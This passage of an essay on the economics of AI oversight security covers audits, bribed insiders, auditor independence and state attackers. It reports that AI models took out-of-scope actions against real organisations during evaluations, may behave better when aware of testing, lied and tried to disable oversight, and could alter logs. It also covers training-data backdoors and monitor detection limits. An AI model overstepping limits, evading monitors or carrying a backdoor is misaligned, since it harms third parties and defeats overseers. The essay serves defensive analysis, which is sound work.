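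A developer that delegates auditing also has to check that the audits take place. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor catches. A monitor that catches 3% of contractors might have checked 60% of them when 5% were cheating, or 10% when 30% were cheating. The authority can't tell which, and a monitor that dislikes the work will do as little as possible. In this setting, a larger expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the authority can induce. A developer can avoid much of the problem by asking for records of completed audits as well as the number of cheats caught.

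### Repeated audits

An audit that misses a fault may find it next time. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls, which are safeguards such as access restrictions and activity logs, and finds 80% of the faults in those it checks. The chance of catching a given fault is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32. Over three yearly audits it rises to 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686. In general, for m of n controls checked in each of c cycles, it is

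1 − (1 − d·m/n)^c.

The formula assumes that the fault stays in place, that the auditor selects a new random sample of controls each time, and that a fault missed once is no harder to find later. If the auditor checks the same eight controls every year, it will never find a fault in the other 12. If its methods can't detect any of the 20% of faults that it misses, the three-year figure falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 63%, and can never rise above 80%.

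Repeated audits allow a smaller penalty when a fault brings in money once and leaves evidence behind, but not when it brings in money until someone finds it. Suppose each audit has a 32% chance of finding the fault. If the fault brings in $10,000 once, the penalty has to be at least $10,000/0.32 = $31,250 with one audit, but only about $14,600 with three. If it brings in $10,000 every year and is audited annually, it will last a little over three years and earn $31,250 on average, so the penalty has to stay at $31,250. An evaluator should therefore keep transcripts and model versions long enough for later audits to recheck old results, and should look most often for faults that keep bringing in money.

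Spreading the checks over time also makes them less likely to find a fault. Checking 16 controls at once finds a fault with probability 0.64, while checking eight at random in each of two years finds it with probability 0.54, because the second selection may overlap with the first. The auditor could avoid the overlap by choosing the second eight from those it hasn't checked. But anyone who knew this would know which eight controls were safe to tamper with after the first audit.

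The same problem arises with dates. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and an inspectee who can count them. Once the inspector has used the last visit, the inspectee can cheat without risk. Burnat and Davidson's simulated auditor, who chose four of 12 dates at random and kept them secret, would have this weakness against a company that knew the total. An auditor could instead decide at random each month whether to audit, with a one-in-three chance of doing so. It would still average four audits a year, and the company could never be sure it had seen the last one. The number would be between two and six in about 88% of years, so the auditor would need some money in reserve for the busier years.

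## Protecting against bribed insiders and dependent auditors

Random audits deter cheating only if the auditor reports what it finds. Someone who stands to lose from an accurate report can pay the auditor to change it, or pay an employee to alter the evidence before the auditor arrives. The incentive can also be legal, such as the prospect of another contract next year.

### A job as a deposit

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government can keep its law enforcers from taking bribes. One of their answers was to monitor enforcers and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere. The job then works like a bond, because an enforcer who loses it also loses the extra pay.

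If an insider keeps the bribe even when caught, honesty pays when

D·F > bribe.

Here F is the value of the job, meaning how much more the insider would earn by staying than in their best alternative. If the chance of being caught is 10%, F has to be $10 million to deter a $1 million bribe. Confiscating the bribe from those who are caught only reduces this to $9 million, because 90% of bribe-takers would still keep the money.

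Suppose 20 people could each corrupt an evaluation, and each expects to stay for another five years.

| Chance of being caught | Job value needed to resist $1 million | Extra pay per person per year | Extra pay for all 20 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $2 million | $40 million |
| 25% | $4 million | $800,000 | $16 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $400,000 | $8 million |
| 80% | $1.25 million | $250,000 | $5 million |

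Relying on pay alone is therefore expensive, and better detection greatly reduces the cost. Becker and Stigler also proposed a way to spare the employer that cost. A new enforcer would pay an entry fee as large as the temptation, receive the interest on it as extra salary, and get the fee back as a pension after an honest career.

Few engineers could put down a $10 million deposit on their first day, but $10 million in unvested shares can serve the same purpose if they would forfeit the shares on dismissal. The amount at stake shrinks as the shares vest, though, and someone in their last week of notice has almost nothing to lose unless they are prosecuted. Employers should therefore withdraw sensitive access as soon as someone resigns, rather than on their last day.

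### What bribers have offered

One case from outside AI gives some idea of how much attackers offer insiders. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $500,000, and later $1 million, to install malicious software on the company's network. His associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom for it. The employee told Tesla, which went to the FBI, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021.

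The gang only promised the $1 million, so the figure doesn't show what the employee would have accepted. But if the offer was genuine, the gang expected to make more than $1 million from the attack, so its estimate of s·G was at least that high.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support contractors to copy customers' data. The breach affected about 69,000 customers. Coinbase refused the criminals' demand for $20 million and estimated its own costs at $180 million to $400 million. A later lawsuit alleged that one support worker in India received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. Such workers earned $500 to $700 a month, according to press reports, so four photographs would have brought in more than a month's wages.

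The Tesla plot failed because the employee reported it, and a briber runs this risk with every approach. Suppose 2% of staff would accept a bribe, and half of those who refuse would report it. Each approach has a 2% chance of success and a 49% chance of exposing the briber. The chance of finding a willing insider before anyone reports the scheme is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.49), or about 4%. If only a tenth of those who refuse would report it, the chance rises to 17%.

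Becker and Stigler also proposed giving enforcers a share of what the victims of a crime recover, so that they profit from enforcing the law. An AI developer could similarly reward staff who report a bribe. For an employee with a job worth $3 million and a 10% chance of being caught, accepting a $1 million bribe is worth $700,000 on average. A reward above that would persuade even someone who cared only about money to report the offer, and a much smaller one might be enough for staff who also care about other things. The developer pays only when someone offers a bribe, but it has to confirm each report so that staff don't invent offers.

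It could also make fake offers, as some police forces do to test their officers. If half the offers that staff receive are tests, and anyone who accepts a test loses the job and gets no bribe, the amount a job must be worth to deter someone from taking a $1 million bribe falls from $10 million to about $910,000. Real offers are presumably rare, so a handful of tests a year could make up half of all offers. But staff may resent an employer who tries to trap them.

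### Who is cheapest to bribe

The people who work on an oversight pipeline have very different amounts to lose. These figures are invented but show the likely pattern.

| Insider | Value of the job | Chance of being caught | Lowest bribe | What the insider can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data worker | $3,000 | 20% | $600 | A few of the comparisons behind a training reward |
| Evaluator | $300,000 | 20% | $60,000 | The verdict on one model |
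| Engineer | $5 million | 10% | $500,000 | Grading or monitoring code, and so many verdicts |

Data workers, like Coinbase's support contractors, have poorly paid, temporary jobs. One worker can't do much harm, but suppose 1,000 workers each supply the same number of comparisons and an attacker needs to slant 5% of them. Bribing 50 workers would cost $30,000, half the price of the evaluator. But if each of them has even a 2% chance of giving the scheme away, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, so an attacker might prefer to bribe the supervisor who assembles the data.

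The engineer costs the most to bribe but can be the best value for an adversary. If changing the grading code would falsify ten verdicts worth $100,000 each to the adversary, the $500,000 bribe returns $1 million. A developer that judges its exposure by salary alone would miss this risk.

All three are cheap when the result is very valuable. In the earlier release example, a false pass was worth $15 million. An evaluator with a 20% chance of being caught would refuse a bribe that large only if the job were worth $75 million.

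### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in November and is due to stand trial in January, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

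Alfozan faces one count of using a device to intercept conversations, or trying to. The complaint does not accuse him of spying for a government or taking a bribe. According to Gioino (2026), *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, prosecutors allege that he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find out where important meetings took place, and a chatbot account linked to his wife to design the recorder. They also cite footage of him looking behind the television on 5 October, filmed by a camera installed after the first recorder was found, and a second recording board that security staff found in his bag. Nobody has recovered any files from the first recorder's memory card, and it is unknown whether the device captured a conversation.

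Alfozan's bail hearings raised the same problem as an evaluator's bond, because a bond gives a defendant little reason to stay if someone else will gladly pay it. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the whole amount, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, and the judge asked whether it would do so even at $10 million. In November the judge agreed to a $1 million bond and said the government had no "spy story". Alfozan was to pay $500,000 himself and three friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was due on 3 December.

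A court filing also describes a member of the Saudi royal family trying to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The charge doesn't depend on that offer, but outside offers matter to any estimate of F because an engineer who can move straight to an equally good job loses little by being dismissed. A briber who can supply that job as well as the money removes most of what the engineer would lose.

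The case concerns the secrecy of executives' conversations, not a false evaluation or a suppressed alert, so it doesn't show what corrupting oversight would cost. It did lead to closer reporting on how AI companies control their own staff. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter limits on what employees can see. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters (in a story carried by AsiaOne) that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code store could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

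OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls and invests heavily in protection against insiders. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, before the recorder was discovered.

Other companies are tightening their controls too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, and that Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs. Raising pay does not deter such applicants, because they never wanted the career that higher pay is meant to give them a reason to keep.

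### Compartments and insider programmes

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how to protect the techniques behind AI progress from theft. They list 44 methods of attack, including bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an accomplice hired. The experts they consulted worried most about people, and much of that worry was about employees who accidentally give away secrets in conversation.

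The report sets out five security levels for organisations to choose from, and leaves the choice to them.

| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and industry best practice | Minimal |
| 3 | Insider-threat programme, formal classification of data, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to reshape the organisation |

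Level 3 is the lowest level that RAND designed to stop insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI developers can probably begin work on it today, but some measures at the top two levels may need government help.

Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know or can reach everything. It gets stricter at each level from 2 to 5. In an oversight pipeline, it leaves a briber with fewer people to choose from. If each person has an independent 2% chance of being willing to take a given bribe, the chance that at least one would take it is 45% among 30 people and 10% among five.

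RAND's framework is about keeping secrets, however, and oversight also needs someone to notice when a result is wrong. If only five people can see how an evaluation works and a corrupt member of the group changes it, only four colleagues might notice. A developer can avoid this problem by restricting who can alter the grading code while letting a larger group read the code and a record of every change. The people making the changes must not be able to edit that record.

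Compartments also have to cover software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access could reveal restricted information to people without permission to see it. For example, locking a conference room is less useful if the assistant will tell any employee who meets there and when.

### When two people must approve

Another common safeguard is to require two people's approval before anyone changes an evaluation or dismisses a serious alert. Suppose a false result is worth $100,000 to a briber and each approver would accept a $60,000 bribe. The briber would make $40,000 if only one approval were needed, but would lose $20,000 if two were needed, because the bribes would cost $120,000.

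Requiring a second person's approval protects against a bribed insider only if the second person actually checks the request. Suppose a briber would gain $100,000 from an approved request. If a busy colleague approves 90% of requests without reading them, the briber can pay one insider $60,000 and expect to receive 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000, for an expected profit of $30,000. A developer can measure how often colleagues approve without checking by occasionally submitting requests that any careful reader would reject.

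Collusion can remove the whole benefit of requiring a second approval. The $60,000 price was the 20% chance of being caught multiplied by the $300,000 value of the job. Suppose half of that chance came from the colleague who now has to give the second approval. If both take part, they cover for each other, so each one's chance of being caught falls to 10% and each will accept $30,000. The two bribes then cost $60,000 in total, the same as bribing one person before the rule existed.

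Choosing the second approver at random makes collusion harder. Suppose ten people are qualified, and a computer picks the second approver after one of them submits a request. If a briber has paid two of the ten and one submits the request, the other has only a one-in-nine chance of being picked. For a better than even chance, the briber has to pay six people, which costs $360,000 at the original price, and any of them might reveal the scheme. The system must also prevent people from withdrawing and resubmitting a request until they get the approver they want.

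A developer can make accomplices distrust each other by promising that the first to confess will keep their job and receive a reward. The promise has little effect if one accomplice manages the other and can block a confession, so the two approvers should report to different people.

Two-person approval at most doubles C. If each bribe costs $60,000, it can protect a result worth $100,000 to an adversary, but not one worth $15 million. For a result that valuable, the developer also needs a check by people it doesn't employ.

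### Auditors who depend on their clients

The incentive in Becker and Stigler's argument works against honesty when the company under audit hires and pays the auditor, because the auditor may then lose a valuable job for telling the truth.

Suppose an AI auditor expects to make $600,000 in profit from future work for a developer, and failing one of the developer's models has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. An honest fail then costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If a false pass has a 10% chance of being discovered, the resulting damage to the auditor's reputation and other business has to exceed $3 million for honesty to be more profitable. The auditor has this incentive even if the developer never offers a bribe or mentions the next contract.

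Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

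- The auditor for each plant was chosen at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

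The last result matters most because more truthful reports were enough to change the plants' behaviour, without any new pollution rules. The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, since most of the parts started together. Random assignment alone, with plants still paying a fee they negotiated, might produce a much smaller improvement.

### What more frequent audits achieved in Indonesia

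Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied the audit rate rather than the auditor's independence. His experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain and that auditors would present the results at a public meeting.

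To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyed local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. The missing share was about 28% in villages with the normal audit rate and 19% in those that expected an audit. Olken also tested inviting more villagers to meetings about the project, which had little effect on average.

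Raising the probability of an audit, p, from 0.04 to 1 reduced theft by only about 30%. An audit often didn't lead to a penalty. The auditors found many procedural faults but much less evidence that would support a prosecution. Some of the corruption also changed form, as project leaders in the audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives. An AI developer that audits every evaluation could have the same problem if its auditors can confirm that the paperwork is complete but can't tell whether the results are true.

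### Applying this to AI companies

In their auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues address both what an auditor can see and whom the auditor depends on. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Brundage and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | A baseline for all frontier developers |
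| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a wider review | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Able to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A higher level mainly raises d, the detection probability. Suppose an AAL-1 audit has a 20% chance of exposing a deception and an AAL-2 audit has a 50% chance. If repeated audits were independent, it would take four at AAL-1 to do better than one at AAL-2. Even four might not be enough, because a company that hides a file from the first auditor can hide it from the next three. Olken's result is another reason to spend on deeper access before more frequent visits.

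To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, modelled on the US body that supervises auditors of public companies.

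A waiting period reduces the value of a future job as a bribe, but not by much if the job is good enough. Suppose a developer could offer an auditor $400,000 a year more than auditing pays, for the next five years. The offer is worth $2 million, and a one-year wait still leaves $1.6 million, which might be enough to persuade the auditor to favor the developer.

The proposal is least definite about who should pay. Brundage and colleagues say that payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients urgently need exploring, but they don't choose one in their main recommendations. One starting point, suggested by the Gujarat experiment, is a fund run by an independent body, into which six developers could each pay $500,000 a year. The fund would randomly assign an auditor to each developer and pay each auditor a fixed $300,000. That would leave $1.2 million a year for administration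 and for a second team to repeat part of every audit. If repeating a fifth of an audit costs a fifth of the fee, the repeats would cost $360,000.

AI audits would be harder to repeat than pollution measurements. As with bonds, pay for accuracy should depend only on claims that someone can check, which excludes judgements such as whether a company's safety culture is adequate. The market is also much smaller than Gujarat's. If only five firms have the expertise and each developer can veto two of them, developers would have considerable influence over who audits them. The fund would have to limit vetoes to genuine conflicts of interest. It would also have to bar its auditors from selling other services to the same developers, who could otherwise reward favourable reports with consulting contracts instead of repeat audits.

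## Adversaries who are not deterred by cost

A fixed fee from an independent fund removes an auditor's reason to please the developer, but it makes no difference to an intelligence agency that wants the audit to be wrong. Satisfying C + D·F > s·G protects a pipeline only from adversaries who would make this calculation and abandon the attack because of the result.

Some adversaries would never be deterred by cost. A government that sabotages a rival's military AI receives no payment for it, so nobody can put a price on its gain (G). Its hackers can work from their own country, where no foreign court can reach them, so the penalty (F) is close to zero. Other attackers have a cause or a grudge and don't compare costs with returns. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which ranks attackers by what they can spend, puts the cost of the 2010 stabbing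 of a British MP at $75. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on making the nerve agent sarin, which it released in 1995. Aum stood to earn almost nothing from the attack, so a defender who based a protection budget on those earnings would have spent almost nothing.

### Sizing by what a state can spend

A defender can instead ask what an attacker is able to do. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on preventing the theft of trained models, sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", each defined by roughly the largest operation it includes.

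| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
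| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise but already have access. At OC4 and OC5, attackers can also use a state's other powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

RAND then sets out five security levels, one for each capacity. It listed 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and used expert opinion to score how feasible each was for each capacity. In general, RAND assigns a safeguard to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it prevents. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that only wants to keep out criminals can ignore them.

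This procedure doesn't use G, so the defender doesn't have to estimate the value of a military advantage. But G still matters when the defender chooses a level, because even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations and have to decide which targets deserve one. A leaderboard for coding models probably wouldn't deserve one, while a monitor watching an AI system that designs weapons might.

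A defender also can't treat the budgets in the table as values of C to exceed. RAND (2024) warns that the cost of an attack is misleading when the attacker is a state. A way to take over the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state keeps a stock of such tools and reuses them. If it used this one on 50 targets, the average cost would be $10,000 per target, and attacking another would add little expense beyond the operators' time. Each use risks exposing the flaw, but RAND says that most intrusions by such groups last for years before they are discovered.

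States can afford the full price anyway. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so a $10 million operation would take at most 2.5% of that. In the earlier release example, a defender who doubled G for safety would plan for $30 million. That should stop a developer and its supplier, but the largest OC5 budget is 33 times that amount.

AI companies are not ready for attackers who are not deterred by cost. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, rates the leading developers' security at roughly Level 3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Their security may be weaker than that in places. The essay notes that an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day Anthropic released it to selected users.

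The levels are also hard to use in a budget because they don't give the defender a numerical value for s. RAND describes a Level 2 system as one that can "likely" stop most OC2 attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that this could be stated as a probability instead, and criticises one developer's still vaguer promise of security "generally aligned" with Level 2.

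Level 5 is years away. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of its requirements, to give developers the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. They began with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. They are unsure whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough without the government's help.

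### Tampering as well as theft

RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, not a model's integrity, meaning its freedom from secret changes. Integrity often matters more for oversight, because someone who alters an AI monitor can make it miss whatever they choose. A thief who copies the monitor leaves the original working, though the copy may help the thief find its weaknesses.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage is relatively easy to notice because it lowers the model's test scores, but subversion may leave them unchanged. A model with a "backdoor" behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose, so an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger will probably find nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne also describe "secret loyalties", where a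 model would pursue an attacker's interests in many situations without any trigger. They think current models lack the abilities this would take but may soon have them.

A single person can sometimes corrupt a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. If each document cost $10 to write and place, the total would be $2,500, which is within a lone professional's budget. Banerjee and Aarne also report that in 2025 a single security researcher planted text in public code that let users get around the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. A state could do more with the same weakness because it could pay for many attempts and for the testing needed to keep a backdoor hidden.

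According to Banerjee and Aarne, no framework comparable to RAND's sets out levels of protection against tampering. Thiergart and colleagues include integrity in their draft and would have companies screen all outside data before a model trains on it. But they acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### What a model has to gain or lose

An AI system fits the rule even less well than a state does, because nobody pays it. It keeps the habits it learned from rewards in training, even though there is usually no reward left to earn afterwards.

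The nearest thing to G is therefore whatever the training has made the model pursue, such as completing the task in front of it. That may have nothing to do with what the result is worth in dollars. The cost of an attack is the computing it uses, but the company running the model pays for that. The penalty might be retraining or shutdown. Either could end the misbehaviour, but neither would deter it unless the model predicted the penalty and acted to avoid it. A model that could do this might also avoid the penalty by hiding what it had done. (Penalties during training, like those for the solver that faced an auditor, can change a model's behaviour without any such prediction.)

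Several models went beyond the limits of their evaluations in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed one case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

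The data was only a marker for scoring the test. Anyone estimating G in dollars would have put it at zero and concluded that the test needed no protection.

Anthropic also found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and AISI's to poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Making the attacks more expensive or the penalties heavier would not obviously have changed any of these causes. The incidents are weaker evidence that models plot against their overseers, since Anthropic explains them as models going too far to finish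 a task.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the problem is improving. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the two organisations differ over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the tests have the same weakness as the laboratory measurements of Volkswagen's emissions.

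### Treating models as insiders

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has proposed managing AI models the way governments manage people with security clearances. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines an insider by authorised access and damaging actions, whether or not the insider means harm. AI models now have access to classified networks, and in experiments they have sabotaged work, lied and tried to disable their oversight. Most insider programmes cover only "a person" or "personnel", so nobody may be responsible for watching the models.

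Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to test models in the specific setting where it will use them, monitor them continuously, and add controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring fail. They also want agencies to define in advance what disqualifies a model from access and how to revoke that access. They caution that misbehaviour in adversarial experiments doesn't necessarily mean models will misbehave in use.

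This is a good case for watching models closely, but Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. One difference that matters a lot for a security budget is that most methods for keeping human insiders honest depend on a salary, a career or the fear of prison, and a model has none of these.

The other difference is that a developer can run many copies of the same model. If two human reviewers each have an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.04%. If the reviewers are two copies of a model that has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both are corrupt is 2%, and it stays at 2% with 1,000 copies. Requiring a second approval can double the cost of bribing people, but it may add no protection when the reviewers are copies of one model.

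A developer can run the same test on a model thousands of times, record everything the model does and withdraw its access in seconds, which it couldn't do with an employee. It should therefore spend a larger share of its oversight budget on prevention and detection for models than it would for people, and a smaller share on deterrence.

### How hard it is to check the monitoring

Detection is useful only if the developer knows how well it works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend, is low. Its reasons include that models probably can't do much in secret and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. But Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against misalignment that is both undiscovered and present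 in everything a model does.

METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

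Their review was also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, however, and they changed none of their conclusions.

The reviewers' doubt is about d, the detection probability, and more testing can only partly resolve it. If a developer plants 300 examples of misbehaviour and its monitor catches them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of examples like those. The developer learns much less about misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant, or that a more capable model would hide better.

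Anthropic's search for incidents shows how a gap can arise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It missed the fourth because it left out a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering material for METR. It then ran a first pass over 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude may share blind spots with the related models whose transcripts it reviewed.

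Deeper access for outside evaluators should help. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic can still remove confidential details. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers still have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see.

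### What remains when deterrence fails

If an adversary will attack whatever the cost, the defender returns to Gordon and Loeb's approach, which bases spending on the expected loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a state with a $10 million budget tries to corrupt an evaluation. The attempt would cost $1 million and have a 40% chance of success, and a false result would do $500 million of harm. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.4 × $500 million = $10 million a year.

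| Change | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| The attack costs $5 million instead of $1 million | $10 million |
| Better isolation halves the chance of success | $5 million |
| Faster detection and recovery limit the harm to $200 million | $4 million |
| The decision needs a second, independent evaluation that is just as hard to corrupt | $4 million |

Raising the cost achieves nothing here because the state can still afford the attack. Each of the last three changes is worth buying, on its own, if it costs less per year than the $5 million or $6 million it saves. (An average is a poor guide to harm that nobody could recover from, so a defender may reasonably spend more than this to prevent it.)

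Preventive measures can cost little. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, which removes one way for a model to reach real systems, whatever goals it has learned. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and checks on where training data came from.

A detection system has to keep working when an adversary tries to disable it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and the models' written reasoning. He argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully as any other critical security system, because a model that could alter them could escape notice.

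Detection also has to lead to action. Rein links to an OpenAI report in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Flagging the behaviour twice as fast would have ended the run about seven minutes sooner, while halving the time between review and shutdown would have ended it 75 minutes sooner. A developer in this position would do better to let reviewers pause an agent immediately than to speed up the monitor.

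Recovery means finding out which results were false and replacing them. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model with a backdoor that nobody discovers for nine months, by which time all the code it has written is suspect. If a monitor were corrupted, every transcript it had cleared would be suspect too. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. An evaluator should also keep a second copy of its logs that the system holding the first copy can't change.

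### Making each result matter less

Lowering the gain works against every kind of adversary, because even one who ignores costs can do less by corrupting a less important result. In the release example, a false pass is worth $2.5 million a month to the developer and its supplier. Suppose the developer releases the model to 10% of customers in the first month, half in the second and everyone in the third, with a new evaluation before each step. If profits rise in proportion to the number of customers, corrupting the first evaluation is worth only $250,000. A state that had slipped a backdoor into the model would reach only a tenth of the customers before the next evaluation.

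The developer and supplier would give up $3.5 million in profit over the first two months even if they were honest. That cost might be too high for a model that could do little harm.

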